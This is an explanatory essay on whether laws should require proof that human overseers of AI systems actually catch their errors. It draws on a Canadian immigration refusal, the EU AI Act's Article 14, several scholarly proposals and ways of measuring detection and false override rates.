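# Requiring proof that human overseers catch the errors of AI systems

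## Human oversight duties and the missing question of whether they work

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system by a person whose task is to notice its errors and correct or stop it. That person, the overseer, may be a caseworker reading a machine's summary of an application, a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis, or a driver in a car that steers itself. Lawmakers in many places now require an overseer for AI systems that can do serious harm, but few require evidence that the overseer notices the system's errors. Several scholars have proposed requiring organisations to test how many errors their overseers catch, or to justify human review before relying on it, and to give it up where it fails.

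A Canadian immigration case illustrates the problem. In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing and a research post at McMaster University, on the ground that her job duties did not match the work experience she had claimed. According to the lawyer Deidre Powell's *When AI gets it wrong* (2026), which draws on the Toronto Star's reporting, the refusal described someone who wired control circuits, built robot panels and did programming and troubleshooting. Adé had never done such work or claimed to. The department said in a disclaimer that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified all the generated content. It also said that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision, according to the Star's account as quoted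 in a Slashdot post, haroldbasset's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*.

Formally, a human made the decision. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister from the same month, states that trained officers make every refusal and remain accountable for it. The note also describes a policy that bars officers from using generative AI to support decisions on applications, though it lists creating summaries among the department's uses of the technology. After the case became public, the department repeated the ban to New Canadian Media for its article *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. These rules did not stop an officer from letting through a job description that a glance at the file would have shown to be wrong.

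Canadian courts do not treat the use of software as a defect in itself. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews Federal Court rulings on Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays application data for officers and, according to the department, uses no AI to make decisions. In *Haghshenas*, an applicant argued that AI had helped produce a refusal. The judge found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that its reasonableness did not depend on whether anyone had used AI. The court has set aside other refusals because the officer's reasons did not address the evidence, and a refusal based on invented duties looks open to challenge for the same reason. Adé's lawyer asked for reconsideration, and the department reopened her file.

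But these remedies depend on an applicant spotting the mistake, and each corrects only one decision. They do not require the department to find out how often its officers approve false content. The records it would need may also be missing. In *Mehrara*, the court cautioned that systematically deleting what the processing tool generates may not be best practice.

### What an overseer is for

Human overseers are usually there to catch an AI system's mistakes before they hurt someone. Another reason to have them is that they can explain a decision, listen to an objection and answer for the result. Their presence also makes people more willing to accept the system, which *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, raises as a concern. The article points out that a doctor's approval does not make a diagnosis more accurate, yet patients may trust it more. If the doctor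 catches no errors, patients gain only misplaced confidence.

Oversight takes two forms. In one, the system produces an output, and nothing happens until a person accepts or changes it. Adé's officer had this job. The overseer can, in principle, stop and compare the output with the file, and the typical failure is signing without looking. In the other, the system acts on its own while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. This overseer may look away, or may notice the error but react too late.

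The Canadian department's operations call for both forms of oversight. Its models automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward visa applications, and officers assess the remaining applications one by one. A wrong automatic approval is likely to surface only if someone monitors the model's results as a whole. The two forms require different tests. A tester can score a case reviewer file by file, but a test of someone monitoring a running system must also account for timing, because a correction that comes after the harm counts as a miss.

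### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The most prominent oversight duty is in the European Union's AI Act, whose strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The Act's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name, to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its extent must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out.

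Article 14 also lists what the overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the drafters describe as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
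- intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

The power to override suits a person who approves decisions, and the stop button one who watches a running system. Deployers of remote biometric identification also may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift that rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate.

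Nearly everything on this list concerns what overseers know or have the power to do. The word "effectively" comes closest to requiring a result, but Article 14 sets no number or test for it. A reviewer can be fully aware of automation bias and still approve an incorrect output. The two-person rule requires a second check but no measure of how good either check is. A regulator could fairly argue that oversight that misses most errors is not effective, but would need to find a standard for judging this elsewhere. The In-Mind article calls rules of this kind "at best, empirically naïve".

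These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. Its Article 1, point (40), rewrites the AI Act's application dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 14:

- Systems under Annex III, the list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027.
- Systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety legislation, must comply from 2 August 2028.

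The rules do not apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards will do much to settle what "effectively" means in practice. According to the timeline in *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others, so there is still time to write a performance test into them.

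### Measuring whether oversight works

Three rates describe how an overseer performs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs in a month and a team reviews all of them.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error prevalence | Share of all outputs that are wrong | 50 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong: 5% |
| Detection rate | Share of the system's errors that overseers notice and correct | The team corrects 30 of the 50 errors: 60% |
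| False override rate | Share of the system's correct outputs that overseers wrongly change | The team spoils 19 of the 950 correct outputs: 2% |

Without review, 50 people would get a wrong result. With review, 39 would, because the team missed 20 errors and changed 19 correct results. If the false override rate were 4% instead, the team would change 38 correct results and 58 people would get a wrong result, more than without review. The detection rate would be 60% in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to determine whether review helps.

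One cause of missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. Measuring it requires a comparison. If reviewers working alone misjudge 5 of 100 files, and similar reviewers who first see a wrong machine answer misjudge 35 of the same files, automation bias accounts for the extra 30. Adé's case looks like automation bias, since her application contained the true duties, but one case is not enough to distinguish it from haste or carelessness.

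Distrusting a machine that is right can do as much harm as trusting one that is wrong. The In-Mind article describes an imaginary hospital tool, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while doctors working alone manage 80%. The article's question is how often the doctors will be able to tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones.

This example assumes 1,000 patients, two possible diagnoses for each, and doctors whose mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's. DocBot gets 100 patients wrong, and the doctors would judge 80 of those correctly. Of the 900 patients DocBot gets right, the doctors would judge 180 wrongly. So they disagree with DocBot 260 times and are right in only 80 of those cases. Doctors who always trust their own judgment have a high detection rate, 80%, and a false override rate of 20%, but they lower overall accuracy from 90% to 80%. Doctors who always defer to DocBot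 keep accuracy at 90% but catch none of its errors. Review improves accuracy only if the number of patients for whom doctors rightly overrule DocBot is larger than the number for whom they wrongly overrule it.

No one can know in advance whether a given group of overseers will tend to follow an AI system or override it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they treated an algorithm's risk scores. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high and low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they explained that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match it. This is a counterexample to the assumption that officials simply obey the machine, but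 it is not evidence that they detect a high proportion of its errors, because a caseworker who disregards a score may be disregarding a correct one.

### Presence, ability and proven performance

An oversight rule can make three different demands, and much of the confusion about "a human in the loop" comes from running them together.

The weakest requirement is presence, which means that a person must take part in the decision. A signature or log entry is enough to prove it, and the officer who verified Adé's file met it. A stricter rule requires ability, which means that the person has the information, training and authority to intervene. Most of Article 14 is of this second kind. An inspector can check ability by looking at the interface, the training records and the stop button, without learning whether anyone has caught a mistake.

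The strictest demand is proven performance, which means the organisation must show, with results, that its overseers catch the system's errors without wrongly overriding too many of its correct outputs. A legal duty to produce this evidence is a proof-of-effectiveness duty. Proposals for such a duty differ mainly in who must produce the evidence, when, and what happens if the results are poor.

An oversight duty could reasonably require only that overseers be able to catch errors, without proof that they do. An employer controls training, staffing and authority, and can fairly be blamed for neglecting them. Performance is harder to assess because it varies between reviewers and with the mix of cases, and measuring it costs money. If able overseers reliably caught errors, checking their ability would give the same assurance at lower cost.

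The dispute therefore depends on whether ability predicts performance, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on AI assistance over time when it was built for immediate efficiency, especially when it gave them direct answers. When the system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors, though their formal power to disagree need not have changed. Spatola wants agencies to test whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, which a check of training certificates would not reveal. Ben Green, who surveyed government policies on human oversight, had already questioned whether people can do what such policies expect of them.

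The closest precedent for demanding evidence about human oversight comes from cars. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and remain responsible. Drivers are in much the same position as case reviewers, with little to do because the machine is usually right and no warning of its rare errors, but they have far less time to react. Under rules such as UN Regulation No. 171, manufacturers must equip these cars with sensors and warnings that detect an inattentive driver and prompt a response, and must demonstrate that this monitoring works before they can sell the car. Researchers can then compare the test results with crash records. The regulators' tests concern attention and don't prove that drivers catch the system's errors, but they still provide more evidence than Article 14 requires about case reviewers.

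## What the main proposals would require

The most demanding proposal for evidence about case reviewers concerns public agencies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers, manuals and court rulings that call for a person to oversee an algorithm. He found them by searching for recent legislation and following academic and press coverage, so they are not a representative sample. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, none requires anyone to test how people and the algorithm work together before an agency starts using it.

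### Making agencies prove their case first

One of two flaws Green sees in these policies is that most research suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often erred in the other direction, overriding recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Green also cites an exception, a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

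The other flaw is that an overseer makes a faulty system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose to buy and use such a system more responsible than the officers who relied on it.

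His alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, applies above a threshold of high-stakes uses and has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report justifying its plan. It must show that the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency weighs how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

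- If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people decide alone.
- If it needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can decide mostly or entirely by itself.
- In the mixed cases people decide alone by default, and the agency may bring in the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

Green assumes that oversight does not work until the agency proves otherwise, so the report must also contain evidence that the proposed oversight works. Researchers would begin with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick to run online, to find where people and the algorithm work badly together and test remedies. They would then repeat the experiments with the practitioners who will do the job. The agency may go ahead only if the results suggest that the algorithm will improve decisions and that the overseers can perform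 their task. It also needs a plan for monitoring them afterwards, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. For local government, Green's example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. This is a weaker check than a council vote because the agency itself still issues the rule.

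### Testing before the system reaches the market

The economist Johannes Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief for the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, proposed three changes to the AI Act while it was still a draft:

- Article 14 should acknowledge that human oversight is not always reliable.
- Tests of whether overseers prevent harm should be mandatory for every high-risk use, as part of the conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements.
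- Where feasible, these tests should include help for the overseers, especially feedback on how their past decisions turned out.

The request for feedback came from an online experiment Walter ran with two colleagues. Explaining a biased algorithm to participants helped more of them notice the bias but didn't improve their decisions on average. Giving them feedback improved both their detection of the bias and their decisions. Walter expects feedback to help mainly where the algorithm, the task and the overseer stay the same.

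In its simplest form, Walter's test compares outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the team that cut the number of wrong results from 50 to 39 would pass, and the team that raised it to 58 would fail. Walter wanted the Act to limit or prohibit human oversight that failed this test.

Walter's brief leaves open whether an AI system should run alone or not be used at all once an overseer who makes things worse is removed. In a later article for The Parliament Magazine, he took the stricter position that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases. He also called for randomised controlled trials of oversight.

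Green and Walter measure improvement against different baselines. Suppose doctors alone reach 80% accuracy, DocBot, the imaginary diagnostic tool, reaches 90% alone, and doctors using DocBot reach 85%. This arrangement meets Green's requirement that an algorithm improve human decisions, but it fails Walter's test because the doctors make DocBot's decisions worse. Green also requires that people be able to perform the oversight, which might rule out the arrangement too, but a law would have to state which comparison counts.

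Walter and Green otherwise agree more than Walter suggests. He lists Green among researchers who would abandon human oversight, but Green writes that simply abandoning it would be the wrong response. Both would let an organisation rely on oversight once it has evidence that the oversight works.

The Act as adopted includes very little of what Walter's brief proposed. The closest match is Article 14's clause on automation bias, which recognises that overseers can fail. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), traces that clause to the Commission's draft of April 2021, almost two years before Walter wrote that the Act ignored human error. Article 14 as adopted does not require overseers to be tested or given feedback, and it does not set out what must happen when oversight fails.

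### Checklists, experiments and standards

Someone still has to check whether an organisation complies with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

A checklist turns the items in Article 14 into boxes for an auditor to tick. This is cheap and resembles existing audits, but it covers overseers' ability to catch errors and not how well they actually do so. It is also unclear how often to repeat the check and where the list should stop, since an auditor could keep adding items about skills or shift length.

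In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect and correct faulty outputs. Researchers can also compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining an output. Langer and colleagues accept that experiments give direct evidence of effectiveness. But experiments also require staff who know how to run studies on people, and reliable conclusions often require several studies. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and an organisation might have to test again after a software update or a change of personnel.

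Both methods are hard to apply when people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring, in which a provider promises that its system will select any minority group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. Yet the employer may judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such figures. A tester would have to decide whether the selection was wrong before marking an overseer wrong for accepting it. A duty to prove that overseers catch errors will therefore be much easier to apply to factual mistakes, such as invented job duties in an immigration file, than to unfairness.

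Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an experiment, which would be run when the checklist gives no clear result. This seems the wrong criterion, because an organisation with excellent paperwork but inattentive reviewers would get a clear result and never face the experiment. Choosing which cases to test based on how much harm an error could do would avoid this problem.

Laux and Ruschemeier would incorporate research on how people work with AI into the harmonised standards. One of their reasons is that Article 14 of the Act makes the provider responsible for overseers' awareness of automation bias, even though the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and working conditions. Another is that automation bias is hard to prove after the event. A single bad decision is rarely enough evidence, and re-running an organisation's review process as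 an experiment would be slow and expensive. A court would probably have to rely on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs that reviewers were not paying attention.

They therefore propose a "state-of-research clause" in the standards, which would oblige providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with the evidence on what causes bias and how to remedy it. The clause should cover every relevant bias, because rules that address only excessive trust in AI give providers a reason to design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many outputs.

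Laux and Ruschemeier chose standards because they thought legislators were unlikely to amend the Act soon, whereas the standards were still being drafted. Legislators did amend the Act in July 2026, but they did not add such a clause. The standards are still unfinished, so this route remains open.

It is unclear how much such a clause would prove. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to balk at the cost. Their fallback is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified, which again would not measure how well overseers perform. The standard would also not apply to some systems, because a provider can decide for itself that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk. Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to check their safeguards against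 automation bias before they claim that exemption.

### What regulators have proposed since 2025

Data protection authorities have moved towards measuring human oversight, but so far only through advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for oversight designed on empirical evidence and for regular external audits of how much operators depend on a system. One such audit covered VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, and found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the officers were careless, because the tool may usually have been right. If operators rely heavily on a system, the EDPS recommends that the deployer treat it as if it were operating autonomously. The paper also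 summarises an earlier proposal by Laux that institutions should publish the results of testing their overseers.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) asks EU institutions whether they track error detection rates and how often staff override the system. It also asks whether they regularly inject simulated anomalies, where this would not affect anyone, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. Other items cover independent audits and reviews of a fixed sample of decisions, for example 10%. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment with no pass mark. Its firmest statement is that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, the institution should not put it into use until it has fixed the problem.

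The Dutch data protection authority published guidance in July 2025 on human intervention under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance applies to every sector, and human assessors should consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs. The guidance describes good review but does not measure it. An academic article, *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works.

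Until the AI Act's oversight duties take effect, buyers and sellers must largely decide for themselves what proof of effective oversight to require. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) concludes that contracts will determine, if anything does, whether the human fallback is real. A hospital could already refuse to buy a diagnostic system without test results showing how well the doctors who would oversee it catch its errors. But patients and applicants, who suffer from missed errors, have no part in these negotiations.

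### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who must prove it | Evidence | Who decides | If the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The agency that wants to use the algorithm | Experiments with laypeople and then practitioners, plus a monitoring plan | The public or an elected body | The agency may not add the algorithm to human decisions |
| Walter | The provider, through the conformity assessment | Outcomes with oversight compared with outcomes without it | Whoever carries out the assessment | Nobody may rely on the oversight; in his later article, nobody may deploy a system whose biases it cannot prevent |
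| Langer and colleagues | Providers and deployers | A checklist, with an experiment where the result is unclear | Internal or external auditors | They propose no sanction |
| Laux and Ruschemeier | Providers, and ideally deployers | Safeguards that match current research | Standards bodies set the content; courts judge disputes with expert help | A breach of Article 14, with a possible fine |
| EDPS checklist | EU institutions, voluntarily | Detection rates, override frequency and responses to simulated anomalies | The institution itself | No set consequence |

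### Would the duty stall useful systems?

An organisation that must test its overseers first will start later and spend more, and some organisations will give up on using the system. Green's rule requires people to decide alone until the evidence is available. If the algorithm would have improved their decisions, the delay harms everyone who receives a worse decision in the meantime.

The proposals limit this burden by covering only some uses of AI. Green's applies to high-stakes government decisions. Walter's applies to the AI Act's high-risk class, which the Commission estimates contains 5% to 15% of AI systems in the EU, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. The duty also matters only where an organisation relies on its overseers. Under Green's proposal, a trustworthy algorithm can handle decisions that need little judgment mostly or entirely by itself, and the agency then has little to prove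 about human review. But if an agency justifies a system by saying that people will catch its errors, it can't show that the system is useful without showing that people catch them.

Vague rules also cause delay. Langer and colleagues warn that small businesses without compliance departments may hold back from using AI because they cannot tell whether their oversight is lawful. A published test with a clear pass mark would remove much of that doubt. Providers could also spread the expense by testing a standard arrangement once for all their customers. Each deployer would still have to run a shorter test on its own staff, because its workload and training affect the result.

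This reply does not cover Green's second stage, a council vote, which takes time and does not test whether overseers catch errors. Green wants the vote to give the public a say in whether an agency should use the algorithm at all. Lawmakers who find the vote too slow could adopt the test without it.

### Does laboratory evidence hold in the workplace?

People in an experiment usually have no backlog and risk nothing by disagreeing with the machine. Real overseers may be short of time and under pressure to accept its output, as in two cases the EDPS describes. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically identified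 supposed welfare overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. In both cases, the same staff could have done well in an experiment that gave them enough time and let them disagree freely.

Green asks for monitoring after adoption, citing evidence that judges' use of algorithms changes over time and that practitioners' responses depend on local details.

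When errors are easier to catch in the laboratory than at work, passing a laboratory test is weaker evidence than failing one. Laboratory tests can also underestimate oversight, because laypeople lack the knowledge that helps professionals notice errors. The Allegheny County staff caught many errors in real cases, even though most experiments had poor results. A bad result with laypeople is therefore a reason to redesign the oversight and test it on practitioners, and evidence from actual use should be able to overturn a good laboratory result. Simulated anomalies like those in the EDPS checklist can provide that evidence, because operators encounter them during their ordinary work. These limits are a good reason not to base a decision on one laboratory study, but they do not justify relying on untested oversight.

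## Choosing what to measure and where to set the pass mark

Anyone who writes a test for overseers must first decide what counts as passing. The same overseers can pass one reasonable test and fail another, depending on which errors count, what the tester compares their results with, and whether each overseer must pass or only the team as a whole.

### What "effective" can mean

After a 2025 research seminar on the subject, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, proposed a framework that judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The EDPS had already defined effective oversight in a similar way, by its positive effect on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

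- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- Error detection: a person identifies inadequate behaviour by the system and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy: a person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone.

A driver who takes the wheel when an alarm sounds has completed a handover without noticing any error. Error detection is closer to what most oversight laws seem meant to ensure, but testing only for detection ignores correct outputs that overseers wrongly override. Synergy, meaning that the human and AI together do better than either alone, accounts for both but is hard to reach. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average,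 than the better of the two alone. Many existing arrangements, including some that reduce harm, would probably fail a legal requirement for synergy.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions. Some of these conditions are easier to test than others.

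| Condition | Meaning | How a tester could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it | Use the override and stop controls, and see whether the organisation acts on overrides |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy | Present known errors and count how many the overseer identifies |
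| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it out, without being too tired or bored to concentrate | Compare results early and late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce risks, with due regard for other interests | Look at incentives and at patterns in the overrides |

An overseer's causal power is the easiest to check, though a tester has to look beyond the interface. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. The Polish job advisers whose managers forbade changes had a pseudo-option.

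An overseer's intentions are the hardest thing to measure. An overseer who marks down applicants of one ethnic group might leave a trace in the override records, but lack of interest is less visible. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), subject experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers. One approach that participants liked was to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. These overseers were willing to do the work, but their approach could miss errors in the other tests.

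*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, suggests measurable indicators for similar conditions. They include how many planted errors (known errors mixed in with the cases) reviewers catch without the machine's help, and how review time compares with the time available. The paper adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing.

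An overseer needs all four of Sterz's conditions at once to catch and correct an error at work. A performance test therefore covers them together, and a bad result does not show which one is missing. The conditions are most useful after a test, for finding out why overseers failed. They do not supply a pass mark, because Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

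### Which errors count

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs. To test for unfair outputs, a tester first has to choose a standard of fairness, as in the earlier hiring example. Langer and colleagues point out in their paper on compliance testing that the various definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. Some unfairness appears only across many decisions, as when a system rejects one group more often than another. A test that scores overseers file by file cannot measure whether they would notice this, so the tester would have to show them a whole batch of results.

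Even a factual question can have a right answer that nobody is able to find out. When a judge requires cash bail because an arrestee might commit a crime if released without it, nobody learns whether the arrestee would have done so. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, an organisation's own records may show one type of error but not the other, so a test set needs cases whose answers someone has established independently.

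American medical laboratories have a test for the people who examine Pap smears, which are slides of cervical cells. US federal regulations (eCFR) require three pathologists to agree on the answer for every test slide, and a biopsy to confirm each cancerous or precancerous one.

The scoring also penalizes more dangerous errors more heavily. On a test of ten slides, a correct answer earns 10 points, and calling a high-grade lesion normal scores minus 5. Someone who makes that one mistake and gets the other nine slides right scores 85% and fails, because the pass mark is 90%. A technician who instead mistakes one healthy slide for a low-grade lesion gets 5 points for it and passes with 95%.

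A rule-writer must also decide whether to count errors that never reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. According to the paper, less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Reviewers could therefore catch nine out of ten flaws in the records they read and still give very little protection. If an organisation claims that people make its system safe, the test should cover the whole chain of monitors and reviewers. The human reviewers' score is still worth reporting separately, because good AI monitors could otherwise hide the reviewers' failures.

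### What to compare the overseers with

Green and Walter differ on the choice of baseline, which can decide whether overseers pass. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment. In it, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system, whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. The paper gives two possible criteria for success: people with AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people without AI.

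While the AI was 90% accurate, the participants reached only 81% with its help, so they failed the first criterion. In the later stages they did better than the AI but worse than unassisted participants, so they passed the first criterion and failed the second. The first criterion, doing better than the AI alone, becomes easier to pass as the AI gets worse. By the end the AI was always wrong, so even random guessing would have beaten it.

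The sensible baseline is whatever would happen without the oversight. If an agency would otherwise let the system decide, the reviewers should improve on the system. If officials would otherwise decide by themselves, the agency should show that they do at least as well with AI as without it. Where both alternatives are realistic, officials and AI together should have to outperform both, which amounts to synergy.

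An agency can compare all three arrangements (human alone, AI alone, and the two together) without letting the AI system make real decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendations in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The random assignment let the researchers estimate how the recommendations affected the rate of wrong decisions, even though some outcomes were hidden. They could also calculate limits on how well the algorithm would have done alone. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge.

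### Separating skill from readiness to object

A reviewer can reach a detection rate of 100% by rejecting every output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply signal detection theory to oversight. Psychologists developed the theory to study judgments based on uncertain evidence. It separates sensitivity, which is how well overseers distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

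Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, which for oversight become:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here d′ is sensitivity and c, the criterion, measures how much evidence the overseer requires before objecting. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. An overseer who objects equally often to correct and wrong outputs has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the overseer objects readily.

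Three imaginary reviewers each check 10,000 decisions, of which 400 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False override rate | d′ | c | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager to object | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 4,808 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Reluctant to object | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 421 |

All three reviewers are equally good at telling wrong decisions from correct ones, so a pass mark for d′ would not distinguish between them. An 80% pass mark for detection would pass the first two and fail the reluctant reviewer, who does by far the least damage. A regulator therefore needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. With a pass mark for detection alone, an organisation could pass by telling its reviewers to object more often, which is much easier than giving them better information or more time.

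An overseer, human or machine, can reject too much correct work without anyone intending it, and a test that measures only error detection would miss the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Across the five, the models caught at least 99% of the planted errors. But as the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of how an assistant had checked them, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The two most advanced models hardly changed. Because these overseers were machines, the results are only weak evidence about people.

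Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. Participants who saw an AI recommendation were about as accurate overall as those who did not, but they accepted a theme on weaker evidence, which is a shift in criterion. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, meaning they were better at telling whether the theme was present, but knowledge made no difference to the criterion. The experiment did not test whether people caught AI errors, so its relevance to oversight is indirect. It suggests that a new screen layout could change which mistakes reviewers make without changing their overall accuracy, and that hiring experts would not prevent this.

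The choice of test cases can shift the criterion too. In *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), the extent of the harm had only a small effect on how well observers recognised discriminatory outcomes, but a large effect on how readily they called an outcome discriminatory. A test made up of cases involving severe harm could therefore produce a misleadingly high detection rate.

### The break-even calculation

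Whether review reduces the number of wrong results can be calculated from the share of the AI system's decisions that are wrong, the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Suppose that 4% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and that reviewers catch 30% of these errors and wrongly overturn 5% of the correct decisions. The 30% figure is illustrative because measured rates vary widely.

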